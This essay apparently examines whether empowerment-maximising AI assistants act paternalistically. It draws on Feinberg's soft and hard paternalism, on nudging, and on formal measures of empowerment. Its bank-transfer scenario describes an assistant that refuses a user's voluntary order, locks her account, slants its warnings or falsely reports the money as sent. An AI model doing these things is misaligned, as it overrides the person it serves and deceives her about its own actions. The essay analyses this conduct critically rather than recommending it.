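# Hard paternalism, soft paternalism and nudging in AI assistants that maximise human empowerment

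## Assistants that maximise empowerment, and when help becomes paternalism

In AI research, a person's empowerment measures how much influence her actions have over what happens next. An empowerment-maximising assistant is an AI system that acts to keep that influence large, without trying to work out what she wants. Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough or to find out whether it is, from hard paternalism, which interferes even with a competent adult's voluntary choice. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later defended nudges, which alter what people choose by changing how options appear, without taking any option away.

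The question of paternalism arises when a person is about to give up options that her assistant is designed to protect. The assistant might warn her, slow her down, steer her elsewhere or refuse to help, in order to preserve her future choices. Whether this is help or paternalism depends partly on exactly what the assistant maximises.

### The trouble with guessing what someone wants

Most designs for assistants treat a person's goal as something the assistant can't observe directly. The assistant estimates the goal from her behaviour and acts on that estimate. The standard formal version is an assistance game, in which the person and the machine maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

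*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what happens when an assistant's estimate of a person's goal is wrong. A robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. The robot guesses B and opens only that door, so she is stuck. If it opened both B and C, it would help her without having to guess. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, since A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

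In a grid simulation, heavy blocks trap a person, and only the assistant can move the blocks. With the person in the centre and two candidate goals, one of them correct, an assistant that inferred goals always succeeded and got her there in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the assistant's list of candidates, and to 50% when the list contained every square on the grid. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stood beside it and waited, and because she had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more. An assistant that maximised her empowerment always succeeded, but she needed 4.8 steps. Ignoring goals therefore protects the person from a wrong guess, but slows her down when the guess would have been right.

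Real people's goals are harder to infer than those of simulated people. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people pursue their stated goals imperfectly, may not know their goals, and change their minds, and that even a slightly wrong reward function can produce harmful behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that a person's behaviour may not be enough to identify their goal. Asking people whether they liked the help may not solve this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. This potential does not mean that users were harmed, but a developer who trains on such ratings could end up rewarding disempowering behaviour.

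Other researchers draw the opposite lesson and want assistants to represent goals more fully. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes recording who is responsible for a goal, which broader aims it serves and how the person is pursuing it, and updating the record as work goes on. A record that the person can inspect and correct is probably less brittle than a guess the assistant keeps to itself. It helps less with goals the person has not formed yet, which is where a goal-free assistant has most to offer. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining the two approaches in an assistant that starts out ignorant of a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to those the person seems to hold.

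### From the robot's options to the person's

Empowerment was originally a quantity that an agent would compute about itself. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers had to write and adjust a new utility function for each case. They proposed a single measure that would work for any kind of body: the capacity of the channel through which an agent acts on the world. Their follow-up, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), described empowerment as the options available and visible to an organism.

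Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the empowerment measure to the human. Under the three laws, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must preserve itself. Salge and Polani argued that robots cannot apply rules like these because even lawyers dispute what counts as harm. As a rough substitute for the first law, they proposed a robot that acts to keep a person's empowerment high.

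One of Salge and Polani's simulations has a laser barrier that would stop a person but cannot hurt the robot. The robot's best position is in front of the beam, where its body blocks the laser and lets her pass, though this matters only when she is close enough to use the gap. Positions right next to her score badly because the robot would be in her way. Nobody wrote rules for either behaviour. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the time horizon is a limitation. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it cannot weigh a restriction now against damage much later, as lawmakers do with environmental policy. The time horizon matters a great deal for paternalism because the further ahead an assistant looks, the more of a person's present choices it will score as losses.

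Later work mostly tried to take the idea beyond toy settings. Du and colleagues tested a simplified version with people steering a simulated lunar lander, and Myers and colleagues found a way of estimating the quantity that scaled to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that predictable code carries little information about where a program is going, so the assistant should write that part and stop where a real decision begins. They trained it on the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by another language model, stayed above a threshold. In a small but realistic test, 18 programmers preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them.

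In a separate line of work, researchers question the measure itself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaced channel capacity with a measure based on goals people might have, which Heitzig and Potham derived more fully in August 2026. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) compared the old and new measures directly.

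### Three measures of a person's options

Empowerment in the original sense is a channel capacity:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\ \mathrm{MI}(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is an action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so the result describes what the person could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in their introduction *Empowerment* (2013) that only the potential flow of information counts. If each action has only one possible outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes.

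Suppose a person has to leave a corridor through a door. With one door open, she has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of empowerment, because she ends up in the same room whatever she does. With four doors open onto four different rooms, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If all four lead to the same room, she has 0 bits again. She also has 0 bits if a lottery decides which room she reaches regardless of the door she chooses, because knowing her choice would not help an observer predict where she will be.

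Myers and colleagues measure effective empowerment instead:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathrm{MI}(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The symbols $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ describe how the person and the assistant actually behave, and $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$. The state at a randomly drawn later time is $s^+$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives less weight to the distant future. In practice, researchers can collect samples of what people do but not of everything they might have done, so the formula doesn't include a maximum.

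With this change, the choice made by the person in the corridor still carries 2 bits if she uses the four doors equally often, but none if she always takes the first door, even though the other three remain open. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, and gives the higher score to the one with a key, even if that agent never leaves. That illustration fits channel capacity better, because under the formula above a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

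Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment raises the lower bound on the reward a person obtains, averaged over the rewards she might be pursuing. The proof assumes that those possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world and that she can eventually reach every state. Human wants are surely less evenly spread, and a bound on the average over possible goals guarantees little to a person with a particular goal.

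Heitzig and Potham bring goals in explicitly, though only possible ones:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

For each goal $g$ that a person might have, $C_g(s)$ is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The assistant computes this from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, without forming a belief about which goal she holds. The exponent $\zeta$ on $C_g(s)$ sets how much reliability counts, and they argue that 2 is the natural choice. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, so two certain goals give 1 bit. With $\zeta=2$, four goals with a 50% chance of attaining each give $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits. With $\zeta=1$, both situations would give 1 bit.

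The corridor shows how the measures differ. In the table, the rooms are the only goals, $\zeta$ is 2, and there is no discount for delay.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open door | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four doors to four rooms, used equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same doors, but she always wants the first room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
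| Used equally often, but one time in five she takes a wrong door at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |

Of the three measures, only goal-based power falls when the person being helped makes mistakes. Channel capacity does not depend on how she behaves, and under effective empowerment, choosing a wrong door counts as influence as much as choosing a right one.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more worrying case. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and the assistant can offer her one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that don't affect any of her goals, and she can't achieve any of them with it. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which gives $8^3=512$ distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets her achieve whichever goal she has, but it allows only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three times,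 or no goal reached), or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises channel capacity picks the useless board, and the gap grows without limit as switches are added.

Goal-based power gets this example right because every goal on the switchboard has probability zero. But it needs a list of possible goals as an extra input, and the results depend on that list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective on its own.

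### Is it paternalism to protect someone's options?

A woman tells her AI assistant, which can operate her bank account, to give all her savings to charity. The transfer cannot be undone. Nobody else depends on the money, and she has not asked for advice.

The last sentence of the case excludes other people's interests, so only her own options are at stake. Those interests are a real problem for these assistants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* argues that an assistant that serves one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's.

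The transfer would end all her options for using the money, including the option of giving it away. Salge and Polani write that an agent that maximises its own empowerment might choose a position from which it could jump off a cliff, just to have that option, but would not jump if the fall would break it. An assistant that applied the same reasoning to the savings would count her ability to give everything away as part of her empowerment, and would therefore have grounds never to let her do it. Goal-based power leads to a milder prediction, in which the assistant asks for confirmation and eventually obeys.

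An assistant that stood in her way might be acting paternalistically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because whoever interferes believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her "interests, values, or good".

The entry calls the first condition, interference with a person's liberty, the trickiest. Threats of force, lies, withholding information the person has a right to, and imposing requirements on them all clearly satisfy it. But a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal may not have limited his liberty at all. The second condition, acting without the person's consent, can be met even if the person doesn't object, since they may not know that anything is happening.

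If paternalism means acting on a theory of someone else's good, though, an empowerment maximiser arguably does not meet the third condition, because none of the three formulas contains a term for how well the person's life goes. Heitzig and Potham design an assistant with no view about what this woman wants or ought to want. Du and colleagues compare a robot that carries someone to the end of a blocked hallway with one that moves the obstacles and lets her walk. Empowerment favours the second. Myers and colleagues make a similar comparison with a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter and does not set the best outcome in advance.

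But the condition in this argument covers more than welfare. Being able to choose later is plausibly one of a person's interests, and many people certainly value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists limiting people's autonomy now to protect it in the long run among the standard justifications for paternalism. The model is John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people contract themselves into slavery. An assistant that blocks the transfer to preserve the woman's later choices closely fits that pattern. The comparison with a parent is also awkward because, on Mill's view as the encyclopedia reports it, the burden of proof falls on anyone who objects to paternalism towards a child, but on anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind.

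Counting options still involves a judgement about what is good for her, because somebody has to decide which differences between futures count. The switchboard shows how much the result depends on that decision. A developer who leaves useless switches out of the list of goals has judged people's interests in advance, for every user at once. Heitzig and Potham openly start from an ethical duty to empower others, and they take inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare.

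If the developers chose the objective because they believed people are better off with their options intact, the third condition applies to them. The objection that software has no beliefs, and so cannot interfere because of one, therefore seems weak.

So the second reading looks right, and an assistant's objective doesn't exempt it from the charge of paternalism. But not everything it does is paternalistic. On this reading, the robot in front of the laser also acts for the person's good, but it doesn't interfere with anything she has chosen. Whether an action is paternalistic must therefore also depend on interference and consent, and the assistant's possible responses to the woman's order differ considerably in these respects.

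The assistant could warn her, for instance that the charity will not be able to return the money. A true and complete warning leaves her as free as she was, but a false or slanted one is deception, which is a clear case of interference. The assistant could also delay the transfer by postponing it or asking her to confirm it. This imposes a small requirement on her, unless she agreed beforehand that large payments should wait. It could steer her by changing her options or how they appear, for instance by showing a gift of half her savings at the top of the screen. She might never notice, in which case she has neither consented nor refused, and whether steering interferes with her autonomy is disputed. Finally, it could override her by preventing the choice or acting against it, for instance by refusing to make the transfer and locking the account, or by reporting the money as sent while keeping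 it where it was.

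## Hard and soft paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill would allow only a warning, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. He made exceptions for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think clearly.

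In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) warned that if the state treats adults like children, they will in time become like children. But he did not want to forbid all protection of people from themselves, because that would remove rules few people want to lose, such as the rule that courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave. His solution was to ask whether the person had really chosen the harm. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a 1973 chapter that reprints the argument, he says the passer-by was right to grab the man on the unsafe bridge, even though the man might have wanted to fall, because most people would not. But if the man listens to the warning and still wants to cross, he must be free to do so.

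Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, adopted the name "soft paternalism" for this approach, in contrast to hard paternalism, which overrides even fully voluntary choices. He would have preferred "soft anti-paternalism". In his view, a choice that comes from ignorance or coercion is as foreign to a person as a choice somebody else makes for her, so stopping it doesn't put anyone else's judgement above her own.

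One of his examples resembles the case of the woman who orders her assistant to give away all her savings. A man who is drunk and badly informed agrees to another man's dangerous proposal. A soft paternalist may stop the deal that night. If the man agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, the soft paternalist may no longer intervene, and anyone who still wants to stop him needs hard paternalist reasons.

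Feinberg was writing about criminal law, so his argument may not apply to AI assistants. Arneson observes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg never quite said whether private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons. But Feinberg appealed to a person's right to sovereignty over her own life, and individuals seem bound to respect that right too. An assistant that controls someone's bank account can also block her choices as effectively as many laws could.

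### What makes a choice less than voluntary

A man sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs, thinking it is table salt. Feinberg counts this choice as completely involuntary, because the man has picked something other than what he meant to. Someone can knock the plate out of his hand without having any opinion about how he should live.

Most cases are less clear, because voluntariness comes in degrees. *Harm to Self* lists many things that can reduce it. The chooser may be incompetent, for example because of severe delusions. Someone may have threatened or manipulated him, or driven a hard bargain from a much stronger position. He may be wrong about the facts or the likely consequences. He may be acting on impulse, or while exhausted, enraged, depressed, drunk, in pain or short of time. Arneson's summary of Feinberg's view also includes bad reasoning and a lack of careful thought. Almost any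 of these could have influenced the woman's order.

| Defect | How it might affect the order |
|---|---|
| Coercion | A relative has threatened her unless she gives the money away |
| Factual mistake | She believes that the charity will return the money if she asks |
| Disturbed emotion | She is in the first days of grief |
| Faulty reasoning | She has counted the same pension twice and thinks she can live on it |
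| Lack of care | She has just watched an appeal and has not thought about next month's rent |

Almost every choice has at least one of these defects, but Feinberg shows that most of them don't always matter. A headache may invalidate someone's consent to a complicated contract, but not his decision to take an aspirin. A person can voluntarily stop doing favours for someone who has wronged him, even if he decides this in anger. If every false belief made a choice involuntary, no one could tell whether a gambler had bet voluntarily until the result was known. Feinberg borrows Aristotle's distinction between acting in ignorance and acting because of ignorance. A false belief matters only if the person would have chosen differently without it.

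In 1971 Feinberg set the standard for a voluntary choice at what Aristotle called deliberate choice, which takes time, information and a clear head. By 1986 he thought this standard far too high, because so few choices would meet it that a soft paternalist would interfere almost as often as a hard one.

Feinberg also distinguished voluntary choices from sensible ones. People who prefer a short, exciting life to a long, careful one act voluntarily when they follow that preference, even if others find it foolish. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a doctor refuses to prescribe a drug to a Mr Roe because it will harm him, and Feinberg considers three replies Roe might give. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, the state backs the doctor, because Roe would be acting on a mistake about a medical fact. If Roe says that he wants to be harmed, the wish is odd enough to raise the suspicion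 that he is ill, and a panel should investigate. If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, and the risk is similar to that of smoking, the state should not overrule him.

The woman could similarly say that the charity will give the money back, that she wants to ruin herself, or that the gift is worth being poor for. If an assistant treated the last reply as a sign of confusion, it would be replacing her ranking of her goals with its own.

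### Why the standard rises with the harm

Feinberg's standard for whether a choice is voluntary enough rises with the seriousness and probability of the harm. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend may correct him but has no right to grab the jar. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in to find out whether he knows what he is doing. He may be equally mistaken in both cases, but the arsenic could kill him. Probability matters too, so a choice that carries a 50% chance of serious injury must be more voluntary than one that carries a 20% chance.

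The standard for counting a choice as voluntary rises further if the harm is irreversible. Whoever judges the choice may wrongly decide that it was voluntary, and people can put that mistake right later only if the harm is reversible.

The rule can be written as an inequality, though Feinberg did not write it this way and doubted that degrees of voluntariness could always be ranked, let alone counted:

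$$\text{interfere only if}\quad v < t(m,r)$$

Here $v$ is how voluntary the choice is, $m$ is the size of the risk (the gravity of the harm combined with its probability), and $r$ is how hard the harm is to reverse. The threshold $t$ rises with $m$ and $r$. When $v$ is unknown, a soft paternalist may also interfere for long enough to find out. A hard paternalist can interfere whenever $m$ is large enough, whatever $v$ is.

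For a gift of all her savings, $m$ and $r$ are both high. An assistant could reasonably let her give £20 to the same charity in the same mood but still check whether she understood the larger transfer. Feinberg's example of heroin suggests how far such checking might go. A would-be user may know as a statistic that the drug is addictive without taking it to heart, so Feinberg suggests that he talk to advanced addicts before anyone treats his choice as voluntary. If he still wants the drug after that, he should be free to take it.

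Feinberg rejects one reason for raising the threshold, that the person's goal is not worth the risk, because it would bring in someone else's values. Not knowing a safer way to reach the same goal is different, because it is a gap in what she knows. So the assistant could properly ask whether the woman has considered leaving the money to the charity in her will. If she has, and wants to give it now, her preference stands even if she can't explain it.

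### Mistaken means and mistaken ends

The terms "weak" and "strong" paternalism cause a good deal of confusion because writers use them differently. Feinberg used them in the 1970s for what he later called soft and hard paternalism, and Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, still treats the two pairs as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two pairs different meanings. It says that a weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes with ends that he considers mistaken. For example, a weak paternalist may stop someone from jumping out of a window in the belief that he will float down, but only a strong paternalist may stop someone from jumping because he values spontaneity.

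With these meanings, the two distinctions cut across each other, because people can voluntarily choose bad means and can involuntarily adopt strange ends.

| | Her choice is not voluntary enough | Her choice is voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The means are mistaken** | She wants to feed hungry children and wrongly believes that this charity does so. Stopping her is soft and weak. | She knows that the charity wastes most of its money but can't be bothered to find a better one. Stopping her is hard and weak. |
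| **The end seems mistaken** | While drunk, she decides that money is worthless and wants to be rid of it. Stopping her is soft and strong. | After years of thought, she decides to live without possessions. Stopping her is hard and strong. |

The top right cell is the easiest to overlook. An assistant that only ever helps people towards their own goals could still override many voluntary choices, since competent people often pursue their goals lazily or badly. Feinberg thought that even weakness of will can be fully voluntary, as when a smoker lights a cigarette that he knows he shouldn't.

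A person's end can be judged mistaken by their own standards or by someone else's. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., a 42-year-old man paralysed from the neck down by a riding accident. A few days later, with his mental capacity intact, he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had considered the possibility of such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can therefore appeal to Mr R.'s own long-held values. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism. His example of external paternalism is a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against her wishes because society considers her religion mistaken. He proposes counting internal paternalism as a kind of soft paternalism, and thinks it is easiest to justify when the patient could come to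 accept the standard by thinking it through.

That proposal stretches Feinberg's term. Feinberg could accept a delay, because Mr R. is choosing death within days of a catastrophe, and such a choice has to meet a very high standard. But if Mr R. still wants to die after he has had time to recover from the shock, refusing him for the sake of his "true self" is hard paternalism on Feinberg's definition. The practical disagreement may be small, since Ben-Moshe also thinks the doctors should give way once Mr R. has talked things through over a long period.

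The risk of misjudging someone's true self seems larger with an AI assistant. If a woman's bank records showed thirty years of careful saving, that would look to the assistant like strong evidence of her true self, and a change of heart would look like an error. Ben-Moshe himself warns that people who claim to protect someone's true self may be projecting their own values. Whether a person's later self has any authority over her present one is a separate problem.

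### Objections from both sides

Arneson thinks that soft paternalists have opponents on two sides. Some want even less interference than Feinberg does. They hold that a competent adult whom nobody is coercing should be free to harm herself however confused she is, a view that Arneson calls hard anti-paternalism. He finds support for it in Feinberg's own language. Feinberg liked to read Mill as giving each person sovereignty over herself like Britain's over its territory. But sovereign nations are free to act on delusions. If Mexico based its economic policy on demonstrable falsehoods, Arneson says, nobody would think that the United States could send in troops to correct it. The analogy therefore suggests that nobody may interfere to correct a deluded person either.

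Feinberg's best answer is that the man with the arsenic hasn't decided to eat arsenic at all, so he is not governing himself badly. A closer parallel would be a government that signs a treaty after someone has secretly switched the text. Telling its ministers about the switch immediately would hardly violate their country's sovereignty. The interference also ends once the man knows what is in the shaker, whereas an invading army would stay until the policy changed.

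This answer works well for ignorance and coercion, but less well for impulse and strong emotion. Arneson describes a man who impulsively decides to race his car along a foggy road and is proud of being that kind of person. It would be odd to tell him the decision wasn't his. Feinberg could agree, since he counts recklessness as voluntary when it expresses someone's settled character. But then an observer has to know the person to tell whether an impulsive choice is voluntary.

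Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, and his other challenge is to ask why voluntariness should matter so much. Luck can give someone a wonderful life without any careful decisions, or bring repeated disaster to someone who always chooses with great care. He concludes that voluntary choice is a useful tool that people should sometimes put aside. He considers it fanatical to ban interference absolutely, even when a tiny amount would bring someone an enormous benefit.

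Feinberg would reply that a person has the right to run her own life because it is hers, not because of the results, so bad results don't refute that right. Arneson also has to say what makes a life go well when the person living it disagrees. Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, argues that this requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, and that Feinberg saw the drawbacks of such a concept as a powerful case against paternalism. Those drawbacks seem especially serious for an AI assistant, because its developer would be choosing the ideal for millions of strangers.

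But Feinberg did not insist on an absolute ban on hard paternalism. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, traces how Feinberg accepted, in the final volume of his treatise in 1988, that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though very little and rarely enough to outweigh a person's autonomy. This concession answers the charge of fanaticism. It also means that there is a very strong presumption against hard paternalism, which some extreme case might overcome.

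### Can hard paternalism hide behind a high standard?

Feinberg thought that every reasonable restriction on self-harming conduct could be justified without hard paternalism. In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, Pope (2005) replies that this seems true only because Feinberg stretched the concept of soft paternalism to include cases of hard paternalism.

A law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during hunting season illustrates the dispute. As Arneson reconstructs Feinberg's defence, the law protects walkers who would wear drab clothes without thinking of the danger, and it restricts those who want to take the risk only as a side effect. It also saves public hospitals money and spares hunters the misery of having shot someone. Arneson then supposes that every walker knows the danger, insurance pays for the injuries, and the hunters feel no regret. He still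 finds the law sensible, which suggests that its real purpose was to protect walkers from their own choices. A committed soft paternalist could reply that the law should be repealed in that case, which doesn't seem absurd. But the example shows how easily someone can find a soft paternalist reason for a restriction they wanted anyway.

The sliding threshold raises the same suspicion, because if $t$ rises far enough, every dangerous choice will fail to meet it. Feinberg anticipated this charge and replied that a soft paternalist aims to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen, and that a high standard serves this aim as long as people can meet it.

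That seems right in principle, but he allowed a sufficiently bizarre preference to count as evidence of insanity, and he thought it unlikely that a man like Mr Roe, who wanted to harm himself for its own sake, would ever convince the panel. Giving away everything one owns is also rare. People have done it for centuries out of religious or moral conviction, and most of their neighbours probably thought them mad. An assistant that inferred confusion from rarity would interfere most with the people whose values differ most from the average, even when their choices were voluntary, as a hard paternalist would.

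It is also not entirely clear where the line between hard and soft paternalism lies. Ben-Moshe credits the philosopher Jason Hanna with showing that some writers draw it by voluntariness and others by instrumental rationality, meaning whether the choice serves the person's own aims. Mill's bridge example doesn't settle which test is right, because the man's walk is both uninformed and bad for his aims. If the test is instrumental rationality, soft paternalism becomes weak paternalism, and the careless donor in the table loses her protection from interference. If the test is voluntariness, soft paternalists have to explain why a calm man who walks onto a bridge on purpose is not doing so voluntarily.

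Feinberg can appeal to what the man would do if he knew the truth. This works for the bridge and the arsenic, where almost everybody would stop. It works less well for the woman giving away her savings. Until she has been poor, there may be no definite answer to whether she would still give the money away if she fully appreciated what being poor is like. In cases like hers, a soft paternalist can make sure that the person has the facts and has thought about them, but probably can't establish much more.

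### What an assistant would have to know

To apply Feinberg's test, an assistant needs some estimate of $v$, and none of the three measures of a person's options provides one.

Channel capacity measures what a person could bring about, regardless of her state of mind. If two identical shakers stand on a table, one holding salt and the other arsenic, her choice between them determines which of two outcomes follows. This gives her 1 bit of empowerment, whether or not she knows which shaker holds the arsenic.

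Coercion can also leave empowerment unchanged. A blackmailer threatens to publish a woman's private letters unless she gives away her savings. Before the threat, she could keep the money or give it away, and the letters would stay private either way. Now they stay private only if she gives the money away. She has two possible outcomes in each situation, so her empowerment is 1 bit in both. Effective empowerment depends on how she behaves, but it doesn't distinguish coercion from free choice either, because it is 0 bits whether she always gives in to the blackmailer or always gives out of conviction.

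Goal-based power comes closer, because it allows for human error, as a rate of mistakes or a degree of rationality. An assistant could use such a rate to estimate how likely it is that an order was a mistake, but a person who gives an order under threat isn't making a mistake. If the list of goals includes every combination of keeping or giving the money and private or published letters, the blackmailer again leaves her with two attainable goals and 1 bit. If the developer lists only goals in which the letters stay private, her power falls to 0 bits. The assistant could tell from this fall that she had lost an option, but not that her order was coerced.

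A developer could represent ignorance as a higher rate of mistakes. Someone who can't tell two shakers apart gets the one she wants half the time, so her power is $\log_2(2\times 0.5^2)=-1$ bit. A tremor that sent her hand to the wrong shaker half the time would give the same result, but labelling the shakers would fix only the ignorance. For Feinberg's purposes, the cause of an error matters as much as its frequency, and a single error rate leaves out the cause.

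The measures may be more useful for the threshold $t$, because they roughly indicate how many options a choice destroys and whether the person can recover them. Feinberg counted certain goods as welfare interests because people need them for almost any plan of life. Arneson's summary of these includes health, mental acuity and some command of material resources. Adding up a person's prospects over many possible goals is a similar idea. But Feinberg's welfare interests extend only to a minimum of each good. The formulas contain no such minimum, so they can also register losses that leave a person well above it, such as a rich woman's loss of her second million.

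An assistant that could estimate $t$ but not $v$ would know that the gift calls for a high standard and would need other evidence to tell whether the woman had met it. It can easily ask her what she thinks will happen to the money and correct her if she is wrong. Duress is harder to detect, because a blackmailed woman has reason to hide it and would confirm the order as readily as a willing one.

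To judge whether a choice is voluntary, an assistant also needs a standard of comparison, which evidence alone can't supply. Feinberg describes a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, whose jailers offer to release him after ten if he takes part in a dangerous medical experiment. His consent is hardly voluntary compared with a free man's choices, but it may be perfectly voluntary compared with the other choices open to a prisoner. An assistant faces the same problem if a woman gives money to a church that expects large gifts. It can't determine from data about her whether to treat the church's expectations as pressure or as part of the life she has chosen.

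Feinberg wanted an official tribunal to settle contested cases, with stricter rules of evidence where the presumption against the choice was stronger. An assistant that both holds the account and judges the woman's order has no such check. At a minimum, there must be some answer she could give that would lead the assistant to make the transfer. If there is none, the assistant is acting as a hard paternalist, however many questions it asks about her state of mind.

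## Nudging and libertarian paternalism

Feinberg asked when others may interfere with a person's choice. Thaler and Sunstein were more interested in how to influence people's choices, and they believed that even committed libertarians should accept some kinds of paternalism.

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, call a policy paternalistic if its makers select it to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, a longer article for lawyers, explain that such a policy is also libertarian if it leaves people free to opt out.

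The word "nudge" comes from Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book, *Nudge*. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024) quotes the book's definition. A nudge is any feature of how options are presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

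According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein counts reminders, warnings, GPS directions and even subliminal messages about healthy food as nudges. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein separates educative nudges, such as warning labels, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. Most objections to nudging concern the architectural kind.

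The meaning of "better off" also changed. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure it as objectively as possible. By the time of *Nudge*, they held that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement, a test Sunstein still uses. This test is more respectful of the person but harder to apply.

### The argument for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein start from evidence that people make predictable mistakes. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if a doctor says that 90% of patients are alive five years later than if the doctor says 10% are dead. In a study of retirement savings, Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi showed employees the likely income from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

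Somebody has to present the options in some way. Suppose the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make them better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. An opponent of paternalism would want her to give them what they would have chosen on their own, but if the order of the food determines what they take, they may have no earlier preference for her to follow.

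An employer with a pension plan has the same problem. Some employees will never return the form, so the employer has to decide whether to enrol them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when a company enrolled people automatically and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since the employer has to choose a rule, it should choose the one that is better for most employees and make it easy for the others to opt out.

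The employer could instead require everyone to tick yes or no. This leads to more enrolment than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment. But some employees would rather not decide, so forcing them to choose is itself slightly paternalistic.

The argument that influence is unavoidable is convincing for defaults, but it doesn't justify everything Thaler and Sunstein want it to. They also defend moving the desserts to another part of the cafeteria, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. The cafeteria doesn't have to do this, so the move needs a separate justification. Their reason is that some diners would welcome help in resisting temptation, which may be true.

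Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan also goes beyond what is unavoidable. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. At the first company to try it, those who joined raised their savings rate from 3.5% to 11.6% of pay in a little over two years. The plan is easier to defend than moving the desserts because employees consent to it, which means it isn't really paternalism in the usual philosophical sense.

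### Why nudging is not the same as soft paternalism

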